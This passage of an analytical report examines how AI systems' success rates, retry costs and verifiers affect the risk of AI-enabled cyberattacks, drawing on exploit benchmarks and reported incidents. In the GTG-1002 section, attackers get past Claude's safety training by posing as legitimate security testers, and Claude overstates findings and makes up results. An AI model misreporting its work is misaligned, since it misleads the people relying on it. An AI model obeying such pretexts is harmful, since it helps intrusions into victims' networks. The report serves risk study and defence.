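Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. They generated up to 1,000 programs per task from each model and used the task's ordinary tests as the verifier. They then ran a much more thorough set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. One task, for example, was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

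Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so they could not have matched GPT-4o however many times they retried.

Stroebl and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, succeeded on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which made up 58% of all tasks, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests passed about a quarter of wrong programs. These figures imply that one attempt per task yields a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong program that passes the tests 11% of the time. With unlimited attempts, these rates rise to 72% and 28%. The model solves most easy tasks almost immediately, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

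If a wrong program does as much damage as a correct one does good, a second attempt is still worthwhile on these figures, but a third does more harm than good. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown when an error did four times as much harm as a success did good. When errors did little harm, the best number was much higher for some model families. The models were older and wrote short programs, and people had written the tests, so the exact numbers don't transfer to network attacks. The limit on useful attempts still applies to any search with a fallible verifier. Stroebl and colleagues exempt tasks with a perfect verifier, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

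How close an attacker comes to that exemption depends on the task. An attacker can easily confirm a break-in, but many reports of flaws in a program may be wrong, and the attacker needs a way to check them. Defenders can make the attacker's verifier less reliable by planting decoy files and servers. A decoy that raises an alarm when opened increases both f and d.

If people have to check what the verifier passes, their time can easily cost more than the computing. Suppose 1% of runs find a real flaw, 10% of the others raise a false alarm, each run costs $5, and an expert charges $200 to check a report. Each real flaw then takes 100 runs on average, at a cost of $500, and comes with about ten false alarms. Checking all 11 reports costs about $2,200. Free computing would save less than a fifth of the total. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would save about two thirds. (What real searches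 for flaws have cost is a separate, empirical matter.)

Fraudsters face the same problem. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose. People who reply but never pay waste the scammer's time, and an implausible email puts most of them off. A language model that writes more convincing emails may bring in more replies without making the scam more profitable.

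### Operations that need reliability

Spies usually want to stay inside a network for months without anyone noticing. If an operation takes 200 actions and each has a 99% chance of passing unnoticed, the whole operation has only a 13% chance of staying secret. At 99.9% per action, that rises to 82%. Pass^k is the relevant measure here because the attacker needs every action to succeed, just as the manager needed every payment batch to be right. Starting again after being detected doesn't help much, because the target now knows it is being targeted.

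Other operations allow only one attempt. An attack meant to coincide with a particular event has to work that day, and an attack that depends on surprise loses it after the first try. In both cases d is 1, so the campaign's chance of success is p. An attacker with only one attempt would choose a system that works 90% of the time over one that works 5% of the time, even if each run cost a hundred times as much.

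Attempts at physical operations are also usually expensive. Each one takes equipment and people, and the result may take days to become clear. A failure can destroy the equipment or get someone arrested, and there is no equivalent of restoring the network and starting afresh. If an attempt costs $50,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $1 million on average before counting the losses from failed attempts.

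Rehearsal can make up for some unreliability. An attacker with a good copy of the target can let an unreliable system fail hundreds of times in private, then use only the plan that worked. The live attempt may then be much more reliable than the system that produced the plan. How much more depends on how closely the copy matches the real network, which will have settings and staff that the attacker didn't know about.

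What an attacker can do also depends on whether they use the system to make a tool or to carry out the attack. If a model writes a program correctly one time in a hundred, the attacker needs only one success, and the program may then run the same way every time. At $85 an attempt, a working program costs $8,500 on average, or $170 per target if it works on 50. An agent that makes its own decisions inside a live network has to get them right again on each target. The claim that unreliable systems are powerful is therefore much stronger for tools that an attacker can test in private and reuse than for agents that a defender can observe.

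### Capability and power

In these calculations, the same system, with a 5% success rate, wins 84% of its campaigns against one network and 6% against another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the verifier study, build a general argument on differences of this kind. They think people debating AI concentrate too much on intelligence and should ask about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". By that definition, the success rate measures a capability, while power also depends on the price of attempts, the defences and the supply of targets.

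A guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain between an increase in capability and its effects on society. Harm occurs when someone deploys a system, so people can intervene at many points. They add that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. In an episode published by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor says that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to gain power in the real world.

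The retry calculation supports much of this, since better detection lowers the chance of a successful campaign even if the AI system doesn't change. A good backup reduces the damage from a lost server no matter how clever the intruder was.

But p and d aren't independent. A more capable system may make fewer conspicuous mistakes, which raises p and lowers d, and it may be better at choosing targets that nobody is watching. Detection is therefore only partly an external limit. Backups, physically separate networks and the risk of arrest are better examples of external limits, because they still work when the attacker's software improves.

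Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in work where errors are dangerous. That is plausible for a hospital, which answers to regulators and can't hand patients to a system that fails one time in five. Criminals don't answer to regulators, and under the conditions above they can tolerate far more failures. The need for reliability that slows legitimate use may therefore do little to slow attacks. A reply to the essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly complains that the essay only touches on the risks of doing things at much greater volume and speed. An attacker who runs thousands of cheap attempts relies on that volume and speed.

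Capability still matters to their argument. They are planning an early-warning system to identify when AI agents cross capability thresholds in particular fields, and they describe crossing these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects. The disagreement about cyberattacks is mostly over how much the other conditions limit attackers, which is an empirical question.

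### Evidence about how attackers behave

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both of Cisco, argue that most cyber evaluations leave out these other conditions. A benchmark identifies a hazard but only partly indicates how often it will occur. Attackers are more likely to use a system that works, but they will also consider whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, takes little skill to use, and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

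Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away money or passwords. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though language models seemed ideal for it because they write fluently and cheaply. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If that closure affected phishing more than language models did, the work of writing emails probably wasn't what limited scammers.

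Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may simply have been adopting the technology gradually. The statistics also count reported attacks, not the money lost in each, so better emails could raise the success rate without changing the count. And they predate agents that can complete a simulated network attack from start to finish. They are good evidence against the assumption that any new capability quickly produces a wave of attacks, but of little use for predicting how attackers will use the systems of late 2026.

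### From one campaign to total harm

To estimate the harm from all such attacks in a year, an analyst can multiply four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time, and do $200,000 of damage per success, the expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 15 each, and the success rate to 7%, the loss rises to about $25 million. None of these changes looks dramatic alone, and an evaluation that measured only the success rate would miss more than half of the increase.

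*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies this approach to nine types of attack. It supplies much of what Swanda, one of the co-authors, said in his earlier critique was missing. For each type, the team first estimates the four factors for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past cases, data about known threats and expert review. The team breaks the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and gives each step a probability of success.

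The team then connects these estimates to scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which is based on flaws that companies have paid outsiders to report. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given benchmark score. For example, an attack with five independent steps, each with a 55% chance of success, has about a 5% chance of succeeding overall. If the experts judge that a system with a certain score would raise the chance for one step to 77%, the overall chance rises to about 7%.

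Expert judgment must therefore supply the estimates that no benchmark can. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the nine attack types in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. For the other types, they used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, often showed much smaller increases and less uncertainty.

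A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges and calculates the loss for each, which produces a distribution of losses. In seven of the nine types, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. It rose significantly again for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor accounted for the increase across all types, and AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

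The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Multiplying the four factors compounds their uncertainty. If the experts' range for each factor runs from a third of the central estimate to three times it, and the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the loss runs from a ninth of the central estimate to nine times it. The human experts disagreed most about quantities. They also disagreed more about harder benchmark tasks, so the estimates are weakest for the most capable systems.

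Unreliability also complicates a calculation like this, because "attempt" can mean a single run or a whole campaign. An analyst who counts campaigns but uses the success rate of a single run would enter 5% instead of 21% in the earlier example, and understate the loss by a factor of four. Easy retries can also push the factors in opposite directions. If AI brings in thousands of unskilled attackers, the average success rate may fall while total harm rises.

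Even so, putting numbers on each link has an advantage over just calling the risk "high". People who disagree about the total can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of getting through a particular step or the damage, and then look for evidence on that point.

### Added risk over existing tools

Attackers already have other tools, and they could have done much of their AI-assisted harm without AI. The added, or marginal, risk of a system is the expected harm if the system is available minus the expected harm if it isn't, assuming attackers have the same alternatives in both cases.

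A profit-seeking attacker will use whichever method costs least per success. If existing methods cost $2,000 per victim and an AI system costs $5,000, the system gives that attacker no advantage, even if it succeeds on every run. If its cost falls to $1,000 per victim, it saves the attacker money and will probably lead to more attacks. An unreliable system can therefore add more risk than a reliable one if its attempts are cheap enough.

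The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks most attackers have little use for the most impressive capability of recent models, finding unknown flaws in software. He argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that attackers look for the easiest way to get what they want, and that simple phishing, stolen passwords and well-known flaws already suffice for most of them. He doesn't expect these attackers to rush to adopt AI tools for finding new flaws.

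His argument applies to attackers who already succeed. The added risk is greatest where existing methods fail, for instance against an organisation that installs every update and trains its staff. Such organisations are also likely to notice a clumsy intrusion, so a system that fails often will do worst against them. Better defences therefore limit the added risk from unreliable agents that operate live.

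They offer less protection against the discovery of unknown flaws, because attackers can search for these on their own computers, where defenders don't see the failed attempts. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Finding such flaws used to require scarce specialists. Most criminals may not need unknown flaws, as Saxe says, but the few groups that do tend to attack well-defended targets, where a success can do far more damage than an ordinary fraud.

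Any estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attackers who use AI with attackers who barely use it, so they estimate the contribution of AI as a whole. A developer deciding on a release would more naturally compare the new model with those already available, and would usually find a smaller difference. If ten successive models each add 7% to the expected harm, each change looks minor, but together they nearly double it. The comparison with existing models shows what withholding one model would achieve, but defenders preparing for the attacks need the cumulative figure.

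## Checking the estimate against tests and directed attacks

Researchers who search software for flaws have published usable figures for success rates, cost per attempt and false alarms. They have published almost nothing on how often attacks are detected, because nobody is trying to stop the researchers. Investigators of real attacks learn something about detection, but they rarely find out how many attempts failed.

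The tests measure two separate skills, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit for it. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't, such as run an attacker's commands.

### Heelan's 100 runs on Linux code

In 2025, Sean Heelan tested o3, which OpenAI had just released, on a flaw he had already found by hand in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, he describes giving the model about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw and asking it to look for flaws of that type. The model had no tools or scaffold, so it could only read the code and write a report. Heelan sent the same request 100 times.

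o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66, and Heelan counts another 28 reports as false alarms. These figures add up to 102. His post doesn't explain why, but he counts the first two in runs and the last in reports, and a single run can produce more than one report.

With 8 successes in 100 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate is 3.5% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan took the difference between 8 and 3 successes as a two- to threefold improvement. He may be right, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 21% of such tests.

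Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, a drop that is hard to explain by chance. In another run, o3 reported a similar flaw that Heelan had never seen, and it turned out to be real. He estimates the ratio of real to false reports at about 1 to 50.

The lack of a verifier was a much bigger obstacle than computing. In the easier test, 22% of the 36 reports identified a real flaw. In the harder one, an expert who spent an hour checking each report would have needed about 50 hours per real flaw. Heelan was unusually well placed to check them because he had just spent time on a closely related flaw. A reader objected that Heelan himself had made the discovery by going through the model's false alarms. Heelan replied that he finds it useful to think of a model as a kind of fuzzer, and that it wouldn't matter if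 99% of the output were nonsense as long as something could filter it.

Even the successful reports had to be read carefully. Heelan learned from some of them that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, but he admits that with so many false alarms he might not have read each report closely enough to find this out.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic automated much of that filtering a year later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that gave each run a working copy of the program as well as its source code, so the model could test a suspected flaw before reporting it. The researchers assigned each run a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final run checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

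They made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. One run, which cost under $50, produced the most serious result, a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network.

As Carlini and colleagues point out, the $50 figure is misleading on its own because nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw. An attacker who budgeted $50 to find a flaw like this would almost certainly have found nothing so serious. The average run cost under $20, so if one run in a thousand succeeds, the expected cost per success is under $20,000.

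Attributing the cost of the whole search to one flaw overstates that flaw's cost, though, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost would be about $500 per finding, although most would be worth much less to an attacker than the best one.

The runs also covered different files, most of which presumably didn't contain this flaw, so one in a thousand isn't the success rate for a single task. Runs on the right file might find the flaw nearly every time, or one time in fifty. Someone who repeated the search couldn't assume they would find it again.

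The same team spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs through FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and found several important flaws. They had not yet found any false alarms there because they used a crash checker, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of at most about 2.7%, compared with 78% in Heelan's easier test. Much of the difference comes from the verifier, though the models also differed.

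A crash checker detects only one family of flaws and doesn't measure how serious they are, so Anthropic hired security contractors to judge severity. Across 198 reports, their ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Paying the contractors adds to the cost of the runs. When Anthropic published its wider claim of thousands of serious flaws in April 2026, outsiders had little chance to check it, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest.

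### From two exploits to 181

The largest change Anthropic reported was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. It turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, so many of the 181 may exploit the same few flaws.

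Later tests gave the same ranking under other conditions. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two university-led benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) starts from published security fixes. Attackers can compare the software before and after a fix to find the flaw, then attack computers whose owners haven't installed the fix.

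| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws, several hundred attempts | 2 successful attempts | 181 successful attempts |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws, two hours each | 15 flaws exploited | 157 flaws exploited |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, up to six attempts each | 0 | 21 |
| 18 Firefox security fixes, three attempts each | 1 | 8 |

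The figures in each row depend on that test's scoring rule. ExploitGym's figures count only exploits that use the assigned flaw. If any route to the goal counts, Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 and Opus 4.6's to 36. An attacker wouldn't care which route worked. ExploitGym also switches off some of the software's defences. ExploitBench leaves an important defence on, but counts a flaw as exploited after a single success. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in all four tests, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts from that test.

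Xiao and colleagues also measured reliability directly by asking three models to reproduce a crash from each of the 18 Firefox fixes, repeating every task 50 times. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 50 runs for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one. Succeeding on all 50 runs implies a success rate of at least 93%, at 95% confidence. A crash is only the first stage of an exploit, but for those seven flaws an attacker using Mythos Preview could expect to complete that stage on the first try.

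The Windows test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. From 21 fixes, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The computing cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.8 came close in several runs but produced none. The $2,000 figure is more useful than the $50 figure for OpenBSD because it is the cost of the whole experiment divided by the number of successes.

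Some of the 13 Windows flaws without an exploit might have yielded one on a fourth or fifth attempt, since three failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger all but one of those 14, and it got complete control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely."

All of this happened in laboratories. The Firefox exploits worked on a standalone copy of the JavaScript engine, and in the exploit stage the model started from a crash that an earlier run had produced. Xiao and colleagues note that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and they measured none of these.

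### What a higher success rate changes

Suppose both models made 300 attempts in the original Firefox experiment. The success rate would be 0.7% for the older model and 60% for the newer one. If an attempt cost $50, the average cost of an exploit would fall from $7,500 to $83. An attacker who expected to make $100,000 from the exploit would already have found the older model worth using. The newer model matters more to attackers who expect to make too little from an exploit to justify spending $7,500.

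A higher success rate also helps attackers when time is short. With three attempts, the older model would produce an exploit 2% of the time and the newer one 94% of the time. Security fixes create such deadlines, because a flaw is useful to attackers only until people install the fix. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The median wait between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users was 19 days. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled Windows computers and 11 days to require them to restart.

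Exploits that combine several flaws gain even more from reliability. If an attack needs two stages and each works 1% of the time, an attacker who can check the stages separately needs 200 attempts on average, 100 for each. If the attacker can check only the finished combination, the average is 10,000. At 60% per stage, the averages are 3.3 attempts with separate checks and 2.8 without them, because one combined attempt covers both stages, so the missing check no longer matters. A reliable model can therefore take on tasks for which an unreliable model would need a verifier at every stage.

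The finished exploit also has its own success rate. Many exploits depend partly on chance and crash the target when they fail, which may alert its owner. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt with an exploit, so buyers value stability. For one of the Chrome flaws, all the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

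The effect of better exploits on real crime depends on how often criminals lack them. Saxe's argument that most attackers can manage with stolen passwords and well-known flaws still applies. But the technology news site TechInformed cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that exploits were the most common way into systems in its 2024 investigations, at 33%, compared with 16% for stolen credentials. Many of those exploits probably used flaws that already had a fix, and the fix experiments suggest that attackers will soon be able to write such exploits faster and more cheaply.

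### The sceptical case

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that is installed on billions of devices. Through an arrangement for open-source projects, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that it listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. (Other accounts, including Epoch AI's, count all four as false positives.)

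Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed security flaws. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than those tools.

His result is good evidence against the claim that the model finds serious flaws wherever it looks. It is weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with the older tools, because those were run first. Stenberg says they had more bugs available, and easier ones, and that each fix makes the next bug harder to find. The experiment also covered only one report on one program. One correct claim out of five is consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, so it can't establish how often the model's claims are right in general.

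The false alarms show where a crash checker stops being useful. Whether behaviour is a security flaw or a documented feature depends on what the developers promised their users, which a crash can't reveal. The same report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them. A verifier that passes every true finding can still pass many that are worthless to an attacker and tiresome for a maintainer. In another AI bug-finding effort on curl, 41 of 45 findings identified real problems, but Stenberg thought them so trivial that he considered dropping out.

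The security startup AISLE raises a further objection, claiming that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, Mythos Preview isn't the only model that can see them. But recognising a flaw is much easier when someone has already picked out the code that contains it. In Heelan's experiment, cutting the code from 12,000 lines to 3,300 raised the success rate from 1% to 8%. A test of recognition also needs to include code without flaws, because a model that calls all code faulty would otherwise get a perfect score.

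Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sorts out much of this disagreement by treating discovery, exploitation and spending separately. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models were equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both scored near the maximum.

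Discovery is harder to judge. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. A better model could explain the rise, but so could more searching, since Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free computing for the work. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 average, so the organisations could have reached it with a model no better than before by searching 3.6 times as much, provided the extra searching was equally productive.

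Systems before Mythos Preview were already good at finding flaws in some settings. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted. Epoch AI therefore thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. These would still be substantial improvements, since checking the reported flaws can cost more than the computing used to find them.

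### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, and the company confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but according to the journalist Sharma, no government or independent researcher had publicly confirmed that attribution.

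Anthropic estimates that the AI system did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it copied. In one example, the system worked for 1 to 4 hours before a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, it spent 2 to 6 hours extracting information from a database, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to decide what to keep.

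The human attackers chose the targets and built the scaffold, mostly by connecting ordinary security tools. The scaffold divided the campaign into small tasks and tracked its progress. The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Once the campaign was running, they decided when to move from scouting to attack, which stolen credentials to use and what data to take.

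PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes outside security experts' scepticism about the estimate of 80% to 90%. Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures the share of the work the system did, not how often it succeeded. A system can do 90% of a job and still fail every time if the other 10% isn't done, particularly if that part is noticing mistakes.

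In this case, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle was limited because some of the checks are easy. Anyone can test a password by trying it, and the group's software automatically tested whether an exploit had reached its target, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes more knowledge.

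Anthropic, which supplied the model, caught the group, so the case differs from the detection formula's usual example. The company noticed the sustained activity in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. A supplier that detects an attacker can interrupt every campaign running through its service, while a defender who detects an intruder protects only one network. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't risk being detected by a supplier.

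### Autonomous attacks since February 2026

In 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the results of early attempts to have an AI system break into a network unaided were "not zero, but they're not great". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, similarly concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted by TechInformed. In research settings, agents had issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The review also stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out an attack from start to finish on its own.

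GTG-1002 doesn't contradict that statement, because people approved its main steps. But by the summer, several companies had reported attacks that appear to contradict it. Alger (2026) describes an intrusion found by the cloud security firm Sysdig in which, according to the researchers, an AI agent did all the work, moving from one exposed program to a private database and copying its contents. In July, Sysdig disclosed what it considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) adds that nobody typed commands or directed individual steps once the attack was under way. The agent got in through a flaw already listed in the public catalogue for 2025.

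In August, the Israeli company Dream described an attack on Taiwanese government systems in which a group of AI agents planned the intrusion and corrected their own mistakes with little human steering. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident and said its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July. Confirming that an attack happened is easier than confirming that no person was directing it, since a victim sees the commands and not who or what chose them. (Sophos, another security company, gives the title of best real-world example to an intrusion that nobody ordered, which raises different questions.)

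These cases make the February statement about reported attacks out of date, but they are much weaker evidence against the judgement about reliability. Each is a success that someone noticed and investigated, and none comes with a count of failed attempts. If an agent completes 2% of its attacks and tries 500 networks, it will succeed about ten times, and the other 490 or so attempts will probably go unreported. The cyber ranges provide better evidence that the judgement is out of date, because testers there counted the failures and newer models completed long attacks that earlier ones couldn't.

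Whether an attack is fully autonomous makes little difference to most victims. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told TechInformed that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find flaws and write exploits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, treats autonomy and harm separately. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Even in the most automated ones, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

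### Which conditions the attackers met

Anthropic's later cases include enough detail to check them against the conditions that favour an unreliable attacker: cheap attempts, recognisable success, harmless failures and a wide choice of targets. One politically motivated, French-speaking attacker targeted 42 parties, media organisations and similar bodies, and broke into at least 14. The attacker avoided paying for computing by searching public software packages for access keys that other customers had left exposed. The attacker also developed a new exploit on a private copy of the software before using it on at least four websites.

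A Russian-speaking criminal group also used stolen keys. It found one method that worked against an AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 others in four days. Its agents' findings were tested again before they went into a report, which removed some of the false successes. But the group most wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen approaches to that all failed. Cheap retries didn't help when the attacker needed one particular, well-guarded target. (Anthropic is describing its own defences here.)

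| Case | Cost of attempts | Recognising success | Cost of failure | Choice of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan's search | Low | Slow, since an expert had to read every report | None | Any flaw in one program |
| OpenBSD search | Under $20 a run | Helped by running the program and a final check | None | Any flaw in one system |
| Exploits from Windows fixes | About $2,000 per success | Automatic | None | Any of 21 flaws |
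| GTG-1002 | Low in human time | Mixed, since the system invented some results | The supplier banned the accounts | About 30 organisations |
| French-speaking activist | Stolen computing | Access was easy to confirm | Reduced by rehearsal and by hiding among the key owners' traffic | 42 organisations |
| Criminal group attacking AI companies | Stolen computing | Findings tested again | Low for the wider campaign | About 30 companies, but no substitute for the unreleased model |

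Spies need more reliability than most attackers. Anthropic describes a group of Russian-speaking spies whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect their malicious software. When a product detected it, the agents altered and rebuilt the software until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. The group used repeated private testing to lower its detection rate, just as other attackers use repetition to raise their success rate. Defenders had assumed that each new detection rule would create weeks of work for such a group.

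None of the attacks in Anthropic's September report needed a technique that defenders had never seen. The attackers relied mostly on stolen credentials, exposed services, phishing and known flaws, which supports Saxe's view of what attackers need. None of the hacking cases involved Mythos Preview or a model of its class, so the leap in exploit writing hadn't yet shown up in them, perhaps because access was restricted or because the attackers were managing well enough without it.

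The cases don't show how often AI-assisted attacks succeed in general, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found and sees only what people do with its own models. The 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. Among them, the most dangerous users stood out less for technical skill than for how well they organised the AI system's work. But a banned account is a sign of an attempt, and Anthropic often can't see whether the attempt succeeded.

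## Deciding whether a system is reliable enough for a job

A criminal who attacks 500 networks can forget the 490 attempts that failed. An employer has to put right every case the system gets wrong, so a success rate that suits the criminal may cost the employer more than the system saves. Suppose the manager from the opening example finds a better agent, one that succeeds on 90% of runs, and wants it to settle 1,000 refund requests a day. It will get about 100 of them wrong every day. To decide whether to use it, the manager can work through six steps:

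1. Describe the job, including the cases that will arrive and the tools the agent may use.
2. List the ways it can go wrong, in order of severity.
3. Set a tolerable rate for each kind of failure.
4. Test the agent repeatedly, under conditions as varied as the real ones.
5. Decide how much of its work people will check.
6. Keep measuring after it starts work.

### The job and its failures

The standards body ISO defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). To apply the definition, the manager has to know what counts as a failure, which cases the agent will receive, and what the conditions are. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can specify these for AI agents in general, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction.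 The manager can specify them more easily because the refund agent deals with one company's customers, rules and database.

The figures below are invented, but they show what the second and third steps might produce.

| Failure | Cost of one | Tolerable rate | Frequency at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing reply that the customer has to query | $2 | 1 in 20 | 50 a day |
| Wrong refund | $40 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
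| One customer's details sent to another | $20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One every 100 days |
| Order database deleted | $1 million | 1 in 10 million | One every 27 years |

At these rates, each kind of failure costs between $100 and $400 a day on average. If all the agent's failures are wrong refunds, it makes ten times as many as the manager can tolerate, so it can't work without some checking. The manager can learn nothing about the last two rows from a success rate of 90%.

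### Failure targets in aviation and process control

Engineers in older industries also set stricter limits for worse failures. Aviation's best-known target is that any failure condition that could cause a fatal accident may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall aim is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 of these failure conditions, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

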